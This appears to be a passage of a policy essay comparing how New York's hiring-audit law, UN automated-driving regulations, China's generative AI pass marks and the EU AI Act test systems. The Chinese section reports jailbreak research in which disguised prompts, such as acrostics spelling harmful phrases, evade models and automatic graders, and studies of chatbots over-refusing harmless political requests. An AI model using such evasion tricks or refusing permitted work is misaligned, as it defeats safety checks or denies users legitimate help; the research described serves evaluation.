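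In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

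DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received only two in two years, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. Applicants often can't tell that software has rejected them, let alone whether an auditor has examined it. Those who try to complain may not get through, since 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP.

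Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the names of the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the detail matters because the lists contained companies that had already published audits. DCWP therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply and overlooked those that had published nothing.

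DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check annual audits more carefully and to consult the city's technology office, but it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It said that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though the second reason is weak because the agency had done little to look for violations.

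Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that DCWP has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and will probably be more aggressive in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such software affects employees, but neither the study nor tougher enforcement changes what a bias audit must measure.

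Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027 employers there will have to tell people when software plays a substantial part in a decision about them. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. This gives employers a reason to test, but it doesn't require testing or prescribe a method.

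### Did better tests follow?

Much of the later research examines why the law failed. Wright and colleagues showed that employers had too much freedom to exempt themselves, and Groves and colleagues showed that auditors lacked data and professional standards. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) used the law as a case study of the access and evidence auditors need. This work should help governments write better audit laws, but it doesn't give auditors a better way to measure bias.

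There is less research on measurement itself. The limits that Gerchick and colleagues calculated for missing data are a simple but real improvement. They also cite a 2023 paper by Filippi and colleagues, which proposed metrics that take better account of the cut-off scores employers use. Practising auditors developed detailed criteria for audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The auditing company Eticas built a program, ITACA_144, to automate the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the problems they met, including unreliable data and poor coverage of some groups. Automation makes the required test cheaper, though not necessarily better. The law deserves some credit for this work, since most of it was meant to apply the city's rules or fix their flaws.

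The required metric doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless but have an impact ratio close to 1. The law also doesn't require audits to cover disability or age, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined covered only the required groups.

It is harder to show that the impact ratio displaced better tests, because nobody has a comparable set of audits from before the law. DCWP describes its calculations as a minimum, and some auditors went further, for example by examining how a company managed its software. But most employers had little reason to pay for more, because DCWP did not reward extra tests and any of them could produce evidence for a lawsuit.

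One auditor defended the law to Groves and colleagues as "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones possible. This defense has some merit. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a table of applicants, without seeing how the software works, so small firms could start selling audits almost immediately. If the city had demanded proof of validity and fairness to disabled applicants, many employers would have lacked the data, and the law might have produced no audits. A common metric also let outsiders compare the audits and expose their flaws.

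The simple metric also stopped very little software from being used. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool because of its audit result, although one employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

The law started a market for audits, as its defenders argue, but the audits still had to improve. The FDA also received poor studies at first, but it rejected them and then specified what a good study needed. DCWP found fault with only one company out of 32 and let auditors decide what counted as test data, so an auditor with a better method had little to gain by using it.

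## United Nations rules for testing automated driving

United Nations (UN) vehicle regulations are stricter than New York's law, which lets employers keep using software that does badly in a bias audit. In countries that apply the UN regulations, a manufacturer can't sell a car with a regulated system until that type of car has passed the required tests. Since 2020 the UN has allowed automated driving in stages, beginning with slow motorway traffic, while governments and car makers worked out how to test it. They produced a precise public definition of safe driving, but researchers didn't check it against real near-crashes until after the UN had more than doubled the speed limit for automated driving.

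### Approval before sale

The regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum's members include Japan, China and other countries outside Europe. Under a 1958 agreement, a manufacturer submits a sample vehicle and technical documents to an approval authority in one country. A testing organisation runs or witnesses the tests. If the vehicle passes, the authority approves the vehicle type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval.

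A fixed test works well for a headlight, which does the same thing every time. Driving software has to respond to other people. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the number of situations the software may meet as "virtually infinite". A car that stops for a dummy pedestrian on a dry track may still hit a real one in the rain. A manufacturer could also tune its software to a known test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

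Testing an automated car on public roads until it is shown to be safe would take far too long, and a software update could mean starting again. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) reports that human drivers have about one fatal crash in every 3.4 million hours of driving. It cites an estimate that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they were safer than human drivers.

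### Regulation 157

Mattas and his co-authors, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe four ways to write a safety requirement. A regulator can set an overall target, such as a number of deaths, and require the manufacturer to prove that the car meets it. It can set a target for a fixed list of traffic situations and test the car in all of them. It can define which crashes the car must be able to avoid. Or it can dictate how the car drives, for example how much distance it keeps. The overall target is closest to what the public wants, but it is very hard to prove that a car meets it. Dictating how the car drives is easier to check but may force engineers into a poor design.

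Regulation 157, which the UN adopted in June 2020, mostly defines the crashes a car must avoid. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without supervision, though a driver must be ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version also limited it to 60 km/h, so on a motorway it was mainly useful in traffic jams. Mattas and colleagues point out that this narrow scope let the negotiators finish in a reasonable time.

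The current text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated driving at up to 130 km/h. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place when the driver doesn't respond.

At any speed, the system must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. That definition might be precise enough for a court, but engineers need it expressed in numbers.

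### A car cuts in

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and a car doing 72 km/h (20 metres per second) moves in front of it from the next lane. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second. If neither changes speed, the time to collision in seconds is the gap in metres divided by 10.

Regulation 157 has a formula for this situation. The system must avoid a crash if

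*time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds*

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 m/s². In the example, the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation measures the gap when the other car's front tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. The formula applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that, so it leaves out the most sudden swerves.

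The regulation also offers two computer models of a careful and competent driver as guidance. The first starts its clock earlier, when the other car has strayed more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its own lane. In the example, the simulated driver needs this much room:

| What the driver does | Time | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 0.4 s | 4 m |
| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
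| Builds up to full braking (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |

The total is about 21 metres. If the gap was 25 metres when the other car began to stray, the driver would avoid it with four metres to spare, so the crash counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid it too. If the gap was 18 metres, the driver would hit the other car, and the model would class the crash as unpreventable. The regulation does expect automated cars to avoid some crashes that a human couldn't. (The 21 metres and the formula's 11.8 metres aren't directly comparable, because they measure the gap at different moments.)

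Mattas and his co-authors designed the second model to represent a more defensive driver. It predicts both cars' paths and brakes if the other car would cross into the lane before the automated car had passed it, gently or hard depending on how close the danger is. In the example, with a gap of 25 metres, it would start braking at 4 m/s², which the regulation treats as comfortable. It can start earlier than the first model because it doesn't wait for the other car to stray a set distance from the middle of its lane.

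### How competent, and how careful?

Mattas and colleagues compared the models with ordinary driving on German motorways. They concluded that the original rules sometimes ignored how drivers prevent a crash by slowing down early, and that their own model captured this better. But ordinary driving contains few emergencies, and the researchers were judging their own model.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) put the models through a tougher test, using 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars. In each near-crash, a slower car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the cars' movements from video and radar, removed the driver's braking, and simulated each model driving instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events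 would have ended in a crash.

The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and the median difference was half a second. It crashed three times. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The first model is slow because it takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, no matter how urgent the situation. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. Real drivers seem to notice that speed and react sooner. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the second model may be too careful.

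The crash count is somewhat unfair to the first model. The researchers chose only near-crashes, so none of the human drivers crashed, but an equally good driver might have crashed in some of the same events. The late braking is more convincing evidence, especially since two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35 and probably less experienced than average. Still, the study left out events in which the driver was distracted or avoided the danger by steering, and 38 American cut-ins can't show how people drive elsewhere.

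These errors affect what a manufacturer has to achieve. If the reference driver reacts too slowly, regulators may excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary person would have avoided. If the reference driver is too cautious, the car has to do better than regulators intended, and may brake often enough to annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also reports that estimates of how many crashes are preventable depend strongly on the driver model.

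The regulation contains no justification for the first model's numbers. The background to them comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members have to pass the test. Nobody has shown that the association made the modelled driver slow on purpose, but the benchmark turned out to be lenient, and governments should have industry benchmarks checked independently before adopting them.

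### Several tests that check one another

Even a perfect driver model would only define which crashes a car should avoid, so testers would still have to check whether the car avoids them. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles developed a broader method, which starts with a catalogue of traffic scenarios drawn from crash records, everyday driving data and expert knowledge. Testers select the scenarios that suit the car's intended roads, speeds and weather. They then combine three kinds of test with an audit and monitoring after the car goes on sale.

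| Part | What it is good at catching | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in rare combinations of speed, weather and traffic | Problems that the simulated sensors, brakes or people don't reproduce |
| Track tests | Faults in the real car during emergencies too dangerous to stage in traffic | Anything outside the few situations that testers stage |
| Road tests | Trouble with ordinary traffic, local rules and events that nobody planned | Rare emergencies, which may not happen during the test |
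| Audit of the manufacturer | Poor analysis of hazards, or weak control over software updates | Bad driving that the company's records don't reveal |
| Monitoring in use | Failures that nobody foresaw, including those an update introduces | Nothing in principle that shows up in the data, but only after the public has been at risk |

The parts are most useful when the results of one can be checked against another. Regulation 157 already works partly this way. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulated results match physical tests, and the authority can compare them with the track results. Simulation can't replace the required track and road tests. The authority also chooses the exact speeds and distances for the track tests, which makes it harder to prepare a car for one known test. During the audit, the authority simulates a fault in at least one component to see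 how the system responds.

The scenario catalogue is the weak point because it can't include a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined. UNECE also doesn't supply software or databases for carrying out its method. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe EU-funded projects that are filling the gap. SUNRISE lets testers search several scenario databases at once. SYNERGIES is developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers the conditions in which a car will drive. CERTAIN, which runs until 2028, is working on monitoring.

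With good enough data, testers could estimate a car's overall risk by adding up the following product for every scenario:

*how often the scenario occurs × chance of a crash × severity of the crash*

This would bring regulators closer to the overall safety target that seemed too hard to prove. But the result depends on realistic estimates of how often rare events happen, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers have tried to define competent driving by asking expert assessors to rate drivers on the road. So far they have a proof of concept for keeping a safe distance on motorways, and extending it to every situation and driving culture in Europe would take a lot of work.

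### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted its first rules for vehicles that handle the whole driving task. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and support its claims with simulation, track tests and road trials. It must monitor its vehicles in use and fit them with data recorders. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

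The UN has two new sets of rules because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation sets out requirements that other countries, including the United States, can write into their own law. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the Global Technical Regulation together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

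Reports disagreed about when the rules would take effect. UN News expected them to do so in about a month, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because Regulation No. 157 took seven months to take effect after it was adopted, according to United Nations treaty records.

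The new rules leave more of the testing to the manufacturer. It has to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, rather than pass mainly on a few defined manoeuvres. This is sensible for a robotaxi that may encounter almost any situation, but an approval authority then has to judge whether the argument is sound. Two authorities could reach different conclusions, and a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one.

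China plans to make its national standard more specific by adding standardised test scenarios to the UN method (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but warns against treating them as the "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA, 2026, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

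### What the limits delayed and what they improved

The UN extended Regulation 157 to trucks, buses and coaches in November 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The higher speed limit of 130 km/h and automated lane changes followed in January 2023.

Manufacturers wanted to sell more capable systems, and regulators needed evidence before allowing them, so both had a reason to work on the tests. The negotiating papers fit this explanation. GlobalAutoRegs' online archive, *UN Regulation No. 157*, lists 169 documents from 2021, including drafts of the track and road tests and proposals on lane changes. The limit on what cars could do probably helped bring about the new tests, since the same people were negotiating both.

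The driver models are a less encouraging example. The UN raised the speed limit to 130 km/h about two years before Olleja and his co-authors published what they believed was the first check of the models against near-crashes. Regulators had therefore allowed higher speeds without knowing whether their model of a careful and competent driver could handle an emergency. Regulators can also tighten the rules again. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records a proposal to restrict lane changes to roads where the car can cope with the speed of vehicles approaching from behind.

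The staged approach was slow. Germany had proposed 130 km/h by September 2020, before the original regulation was in force, and had to wait more than two years. The rules for driverless vehicles took until 2026. The delay may have led to deaths if automated cars are safer than human drivers, or saved lives if early versions were dangerous, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either number.

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator can investigate defects and order recalls, but it doesn't approve vehicle types before sale. Some states add their own controls, such as California's permit requirement for driverless cars. By late 2023, when Regulation 157 still required someone in the driver's seat, researchers at the American robotaxi company Waymo had published crash data from 7.1 million miles without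 a human driver.

Self-certification lets a capable company move sooner, but it also lets the company decide when its testing is good enough. This doesn't show that UN rules kept robotaxis out of Europe. The EU adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, and American companies had more money and years of experience in particular cities. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party, says the new regulation breaks a decade-long "deadlock". But many of that decade's failed predictions were about technology that didn't work yet.

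The American experience also weakens the claim that better tests require an approval law. Waymo developed its own model of how an attentive driver reacts to surprising events in traffic, and Olleja and his co-authors recommend that regulators consider it. Waymo had reasons besides an approval law to prove its cars safe, such as lawsuits, state permits and passengers' fears.

UN rules have nevertheless created demand for testing methods. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025) advertises driver models to companies that assess automated cars. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (August 2026) reported that the EU-funded BERTHA project had built new models reflecting how differently people drive. The regulation's clearest contribution was to publish every parameter of its reference drivers. Olleja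 and his co-authors could therefore run them on real near-crashes, without a manufacturer's permission, and show where they failed.

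## China's pass marks for generative AI services

China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services require a service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, and they limit how many harmless questions it may refuse. Researchers built Chinese safety benchmarks and automatic graders in response to these targets. But each company writes its own questions, the pass mark has no margin of error, and much of the test concerns political content.

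### Filing before launch

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file with the regulator before launch.

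By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only call a filed model go through a simpler registration with a local office, which 955 had completed. The notice doesn't report rejections or waiting times, so it doesn't show how many services the regulator delayed or stopped, or whether those services were dangerous.

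### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

In February 2024 a national standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it set a clear standard for the security assessment. An expanded version, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Government institutes and universities helped to draft both documents, as did companies that would have to take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek.

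Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two failures, inaccurate and unhelpful content, in sensitive services such as medical advice

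The company builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each. It uses the third bank to check that the model will still discuss subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might produce a risky answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
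| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and 20 on each of the others. No risk has its own pass mark. Fifty questions on terrorism would make up only 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could answer all of them badly and still reach 90% overall.

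Training data has its own pass marks. People must check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

Under the 2024 document, a company could assess itself or hire someone else to do it. It submitted the assessment report when it filed. A self-assessment needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance. A company that missed a requirement had to explain why and describe how it would fix the problem. The document doesn't say that missing a pass mark ends the application, so the regulator appears to have had some discretion.

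### What changed in 2025

The new standard kept the same pass marks and sample sizes. The main change to the test is that the question banks must now cover every language and medium the service supports, including images, audio and video. The 2024 document required separate checks of the answers by people, by keyword search and by a classifier (software trained to sort text into categories). The new standard combines the two automated checks. It also specifies what evidence assessors should examine for each requirement, and requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

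The legal weight of the numbers is less clear. In 2024 the minimum of 2,000 questions was only a recommendation. The 2025 standard words it more firmly, but puts both it and the limits on refusals in an appendix marked "for reference". The 90% pass mark is in the main text. The standard as a whole is a recommended national one ("GB/T"), although it is meant to support the compulsory filing process. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

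### A model that should fail can pass

Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions that a tester might reasonably ask. It is below the pass mark and should fail. On a random sample of 1,000 questions it will get 890 right on average, but the number will vary from sample to sample. The standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is

*√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9 answers*

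The model needs 900 to pass, which is about one standard deviation above its average. It will get there about one time in six. The same calculation for other models gives:

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test easily distinguishes an 85% model from a 95% model, but it often misclassifies models close to the pass mark. The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse will meet the 95% pass mark about one time in ten.

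To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is at least 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. But a model with a true rate of 91% would then fail nearly three times in four. Asking more questions makes it less likely that a model below 90% passes or that one above 90% fails. With 10,000 questions and the original 90% pass mark, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass less than one time in 1,000.

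These figures are for a single check. The Chinese rules require both a manual and an automated check, and if each used a separate sample, the 89% model would pass both about 3% of the time. But neither document limits how often a company can try again. With four independent attempts at a single check, the 89% model would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

### The choice of questions matters more

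In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 plain questions and statements covering 269 risks, and disguised these in 21 ways to produce 8,877 more prompts. One method was to request lines of text whose first characters spelled out a harmful phrase. Four Chinese models gave unsafe answers to 0.9–3.4% of the plain prompts and 11.7–30.1% of the disguised ones.

Under the official test's limit of 10% unsafe answers, all four models would pass on the plain prompts and fail on the disguised ones. The researchers, some of whom work for iFlytek, based their test on an internal company policy instead of the official list, so their results don't show whether these models comply with the rules. They do show that a company that picks its own questions has a lot of control over its score. The official documents require a minimum number of questions on each risk but don't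 say how hard the questions should be.

According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks (2026)*, China's interim measures and similar rules elsewhere don't mandate a particular benchmark, but if companies use test scores to show compliance, it matters more whether the tests measure what they are supposed to.

### Benchmarks built on the official list

Chinese safety testing predates these rules. In April 2023, three months before the interim measures, *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of handwritten prompts, used a language model to grade the answers, and ranked models on a public leaderboard hosted by Tsinghua University. In the month TC260-003 came out, *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models failed to refuse harmful requests and whether they refused harmless ones.

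The rules gave researchers a common list of risks. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) took the 31 risk categories in *CHiSafetyBench* directly from the official requirements. They work for China Unicom, a telecoms company that helped to draft TC260-003. The benchmark has 1,567 multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise risky content, and 563 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The ten Chinese models they tested scored between 41% and 91% on the multiple-choice questions.

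The best model refused only 70% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, far below the official pass mark of 95%, though a company's own question bank might be easier. But when that model didn't refuse, it usually gave a harmless answer, and only 0.4% of its answers were harmful. Refusal rates can therefore make a model look much more dangerous than it is.

In this benchmark, the models' refusal rates were 25 to 50 percentage points lower when a risky question came at the end of a conversation than when it was asked on its own. The official documents don't require companies to test conversations of several turns, so a company could follow the rules and still miss this weakness.

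Other researchers also started from Chinese regulations. *ChineseSafe* (Jing, Wei and colleagues, 2024) collected 205,034 examples in ten categories to match China's rules on internet content, including political material and words disguised with similar-sounding characters. It found that many models had weaknesses that could create legal risks in China. *JailBench* (2025) expanded the official requirements into 40 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which compares models with rules from several governments, measured refusals in 23 categories drawn from five Chinese regulations and found no model that fully matched them.

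These papers are good evidence that the rules influenced what researchers tested, but weaker evidence that the rules produced new testing methods, because question banks, refusal tests and AI graders already existed. Researchers would probably have built more Chinese benchmarks without the rules as Chinese models spread, but they would have had less reason to use the government's categories.

### Who grades the answers?

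A company that has to test thousands of answers, and retest after important updates, will want software to do some of the grading. Under the official documents, it should have classifiers that cover all 31 risks. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier with five groups and 31 subcategories, citing the interim measures as one basis for these categories. They trained it on 405,007 examples and tested it on 51,745. It scored 89.8 out of 100 on F1, about 16% higher than the next best system. F1 combines how much of the harmful material a classifier catches with how often the material it flags is actually harmful. However, a majority vote of other AI models decided which examples counted as harmful, so the score partly measures agreement with those models.

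Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, a Qwen model, with three people on 563 answers and found a strong correlation (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Qwen models also came top of their benchmark, so the grader may have favoured its own family. The comparison with human judgments makes this less worrying, but a grader from an unrelated family would have been better.

Yang and colleagues tested seven automatic graders on answers to their disguised questions. No grader both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. All seven did poorly when the harmful message was hidden in the first characters of the lines. A company using a weak grader could get a higher score without a safer model. The manual check offers some protection, though the people doing it may work for the same company.

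### Refusing too much

The limit on needless refusals is one of the best parts of the Chinese test, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing anything sensitive. But the company again chooses the questions, so it can pick ones that are easy to recognise as harmless.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on 2,303 questions. Three legal experts labelled a sample of 249 to check the automatic judges. Chinese models complied more than foreign ones, although the gap was smaller on commercial subjects. Some models scored high partly by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. The paper suggests that models that refuse too readily may be following rigid rules of thumb without having learned the principles.

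In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help people organise than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more likely to remove posts that might bring people together than posts that only criticised officials.

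Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models refused some political criticism that involved no organising. They argue that developers have a reason to be overcautious, because leaving forbidden content available is a legal risk. Their experiments can't show that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)* found that some Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, but the popular Wenxiaoyan showed no clear difference.

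### What exact pass marks encourage

Exact numbers have advantages. Unlike a New York auditor choosing test data, a Chinese start-up can look up in the standard how many questions to write and what score it needs. Researchers can design tools for the same requirements, and outsiders can criticise those requirements. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024) (2024)*, a comparison of government rules and company policies, notes that China's rules specify the minimum amount of test data and the acceptable level of risk.

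The score's main drawback is that it treats inciting subversion, age discrimination and leaking a trade secret as the same kind of failure. A model could improve its score by protecting users' privacy or by avoiding political arguments, and the total wouldn't show which. That may satisfy a government that wants to control political speech, but the score has poor construct validity as a measure of whether a model is safe for its users.

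Companies can also train for the test. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. This is normal engineering, but the standard doesn't require companies to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model might learn to handle familiar questions without becoming safer on new ones. Monthly updates to the question banks should help if the new questions are really different, but outsiders would struggle to check because the standard doesn't require companies to publish their questions or assessment reports.

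### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The 2024 document briefly mentioned much more severe risks. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possibility that AI could help someone write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass marks for these risks.

The 2025 standard leaves out that passage and has no test for these abilities. It does require companies to guard against attacks on their own models, and its categories of terrorist and illegal content might cover some requests for help with weapons. But checking whether a chatbot promotes terrorism doesn't measure how much it could help someone make a pathogen. The filing requirement isn't designed to find models with these abilities either, because it depends on a service's influence on public opinion, and a model's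 skill at hacking doesn't by itself trigger it.

Some Chinese researchers have studied severe risks without being required to. *CRiskEval* (2024) covers 21 types of "frontier" risk, using its own categories and four levels of severity. It found that larger models tended more towards risky answers. This finding is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon.

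## The EU's high-risk AI rules and the standards that came late

Unlike China's chatbot rules, which set exact pass marks, the EU's AI Act sets no scores for the systems it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the details to European standards bodies, which didn't finish in time. An amendment postponing many of the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The Act has prompted a lot of work on testing, but no company has yet had to test a high-risk system under these rules.

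### Regulating AI like a product

The Act follows a method the EU has used since 1985 for goods such as toys and machinery. The law sets broad "essential requirements", and technical standards explain how to meet them. High-risk systems are either used for listed purposes, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, or part of products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices.

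In its reply to a complaint about the AI standards, the European Commission describes how a harmonised standard gets its legal force. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standard, then checks whether the finished text reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must find and defend their own way of complying.

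### A CV-screening tool, from requirement to file

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads CVs and produces a shortlist. The Act requires the company to identify the risks and test the software against measures and thresholds that the company itself chooses in advance.

| Requirement | What the company might do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable data | Check that the CVs used for training and testing resemble those of future applicants | How close the resemblance must be |
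| Logging | Record each shortlisting decision so that someone can trace an error | How much detail to record |
| Human oversight | See whether recruiters notice and overrule bad recommendations | How often they have to succeed |
| Accuracy and robustness | Compare the shortlist with expert judgments, and check whether rewording a CV changes the result | Which measure to use and what score is enough |

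The last row is harder than it looks. Imagine that experienced recruiters have already judged 1,000 test applicants, and the software produces these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 72 (12%) | 48 (12%) |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 48 (80% of qualified men) | 22 (55% of qualified women) |

The software classified 920 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 92%, but software that rejected everybody would score 90%. It shortlisted the same share of men and women, so its impact ratio under New York's rules would be a perfect 1. Yet it shortlisted 80% of the qualified men and only 55% of the qualified women. Because the test included so few qualified applicants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 43 percentage points. The Act doesn't specify which of these figures matters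 most, how large a gap is acceptable or how many applicants to test.

To make the same comparison by ethnicity, the company needs data that EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act lets the company use this data to detect and correct bias if other data won't do, but requires the company to delete it afterwards. This could ease the lack of such data that weakened many of New York's audits, though applicants may still decline to state their ethnicity.

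The company puts its design choices, data, test methods and results in a technical file. It then signs a declaration that the software complies, adds the CE mark used on other European products and registers the system in an EU database. For hiring software, the company does this conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to check the tests before the software goes on sale. Regulators can ask for the file later.

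### Five years of drafting

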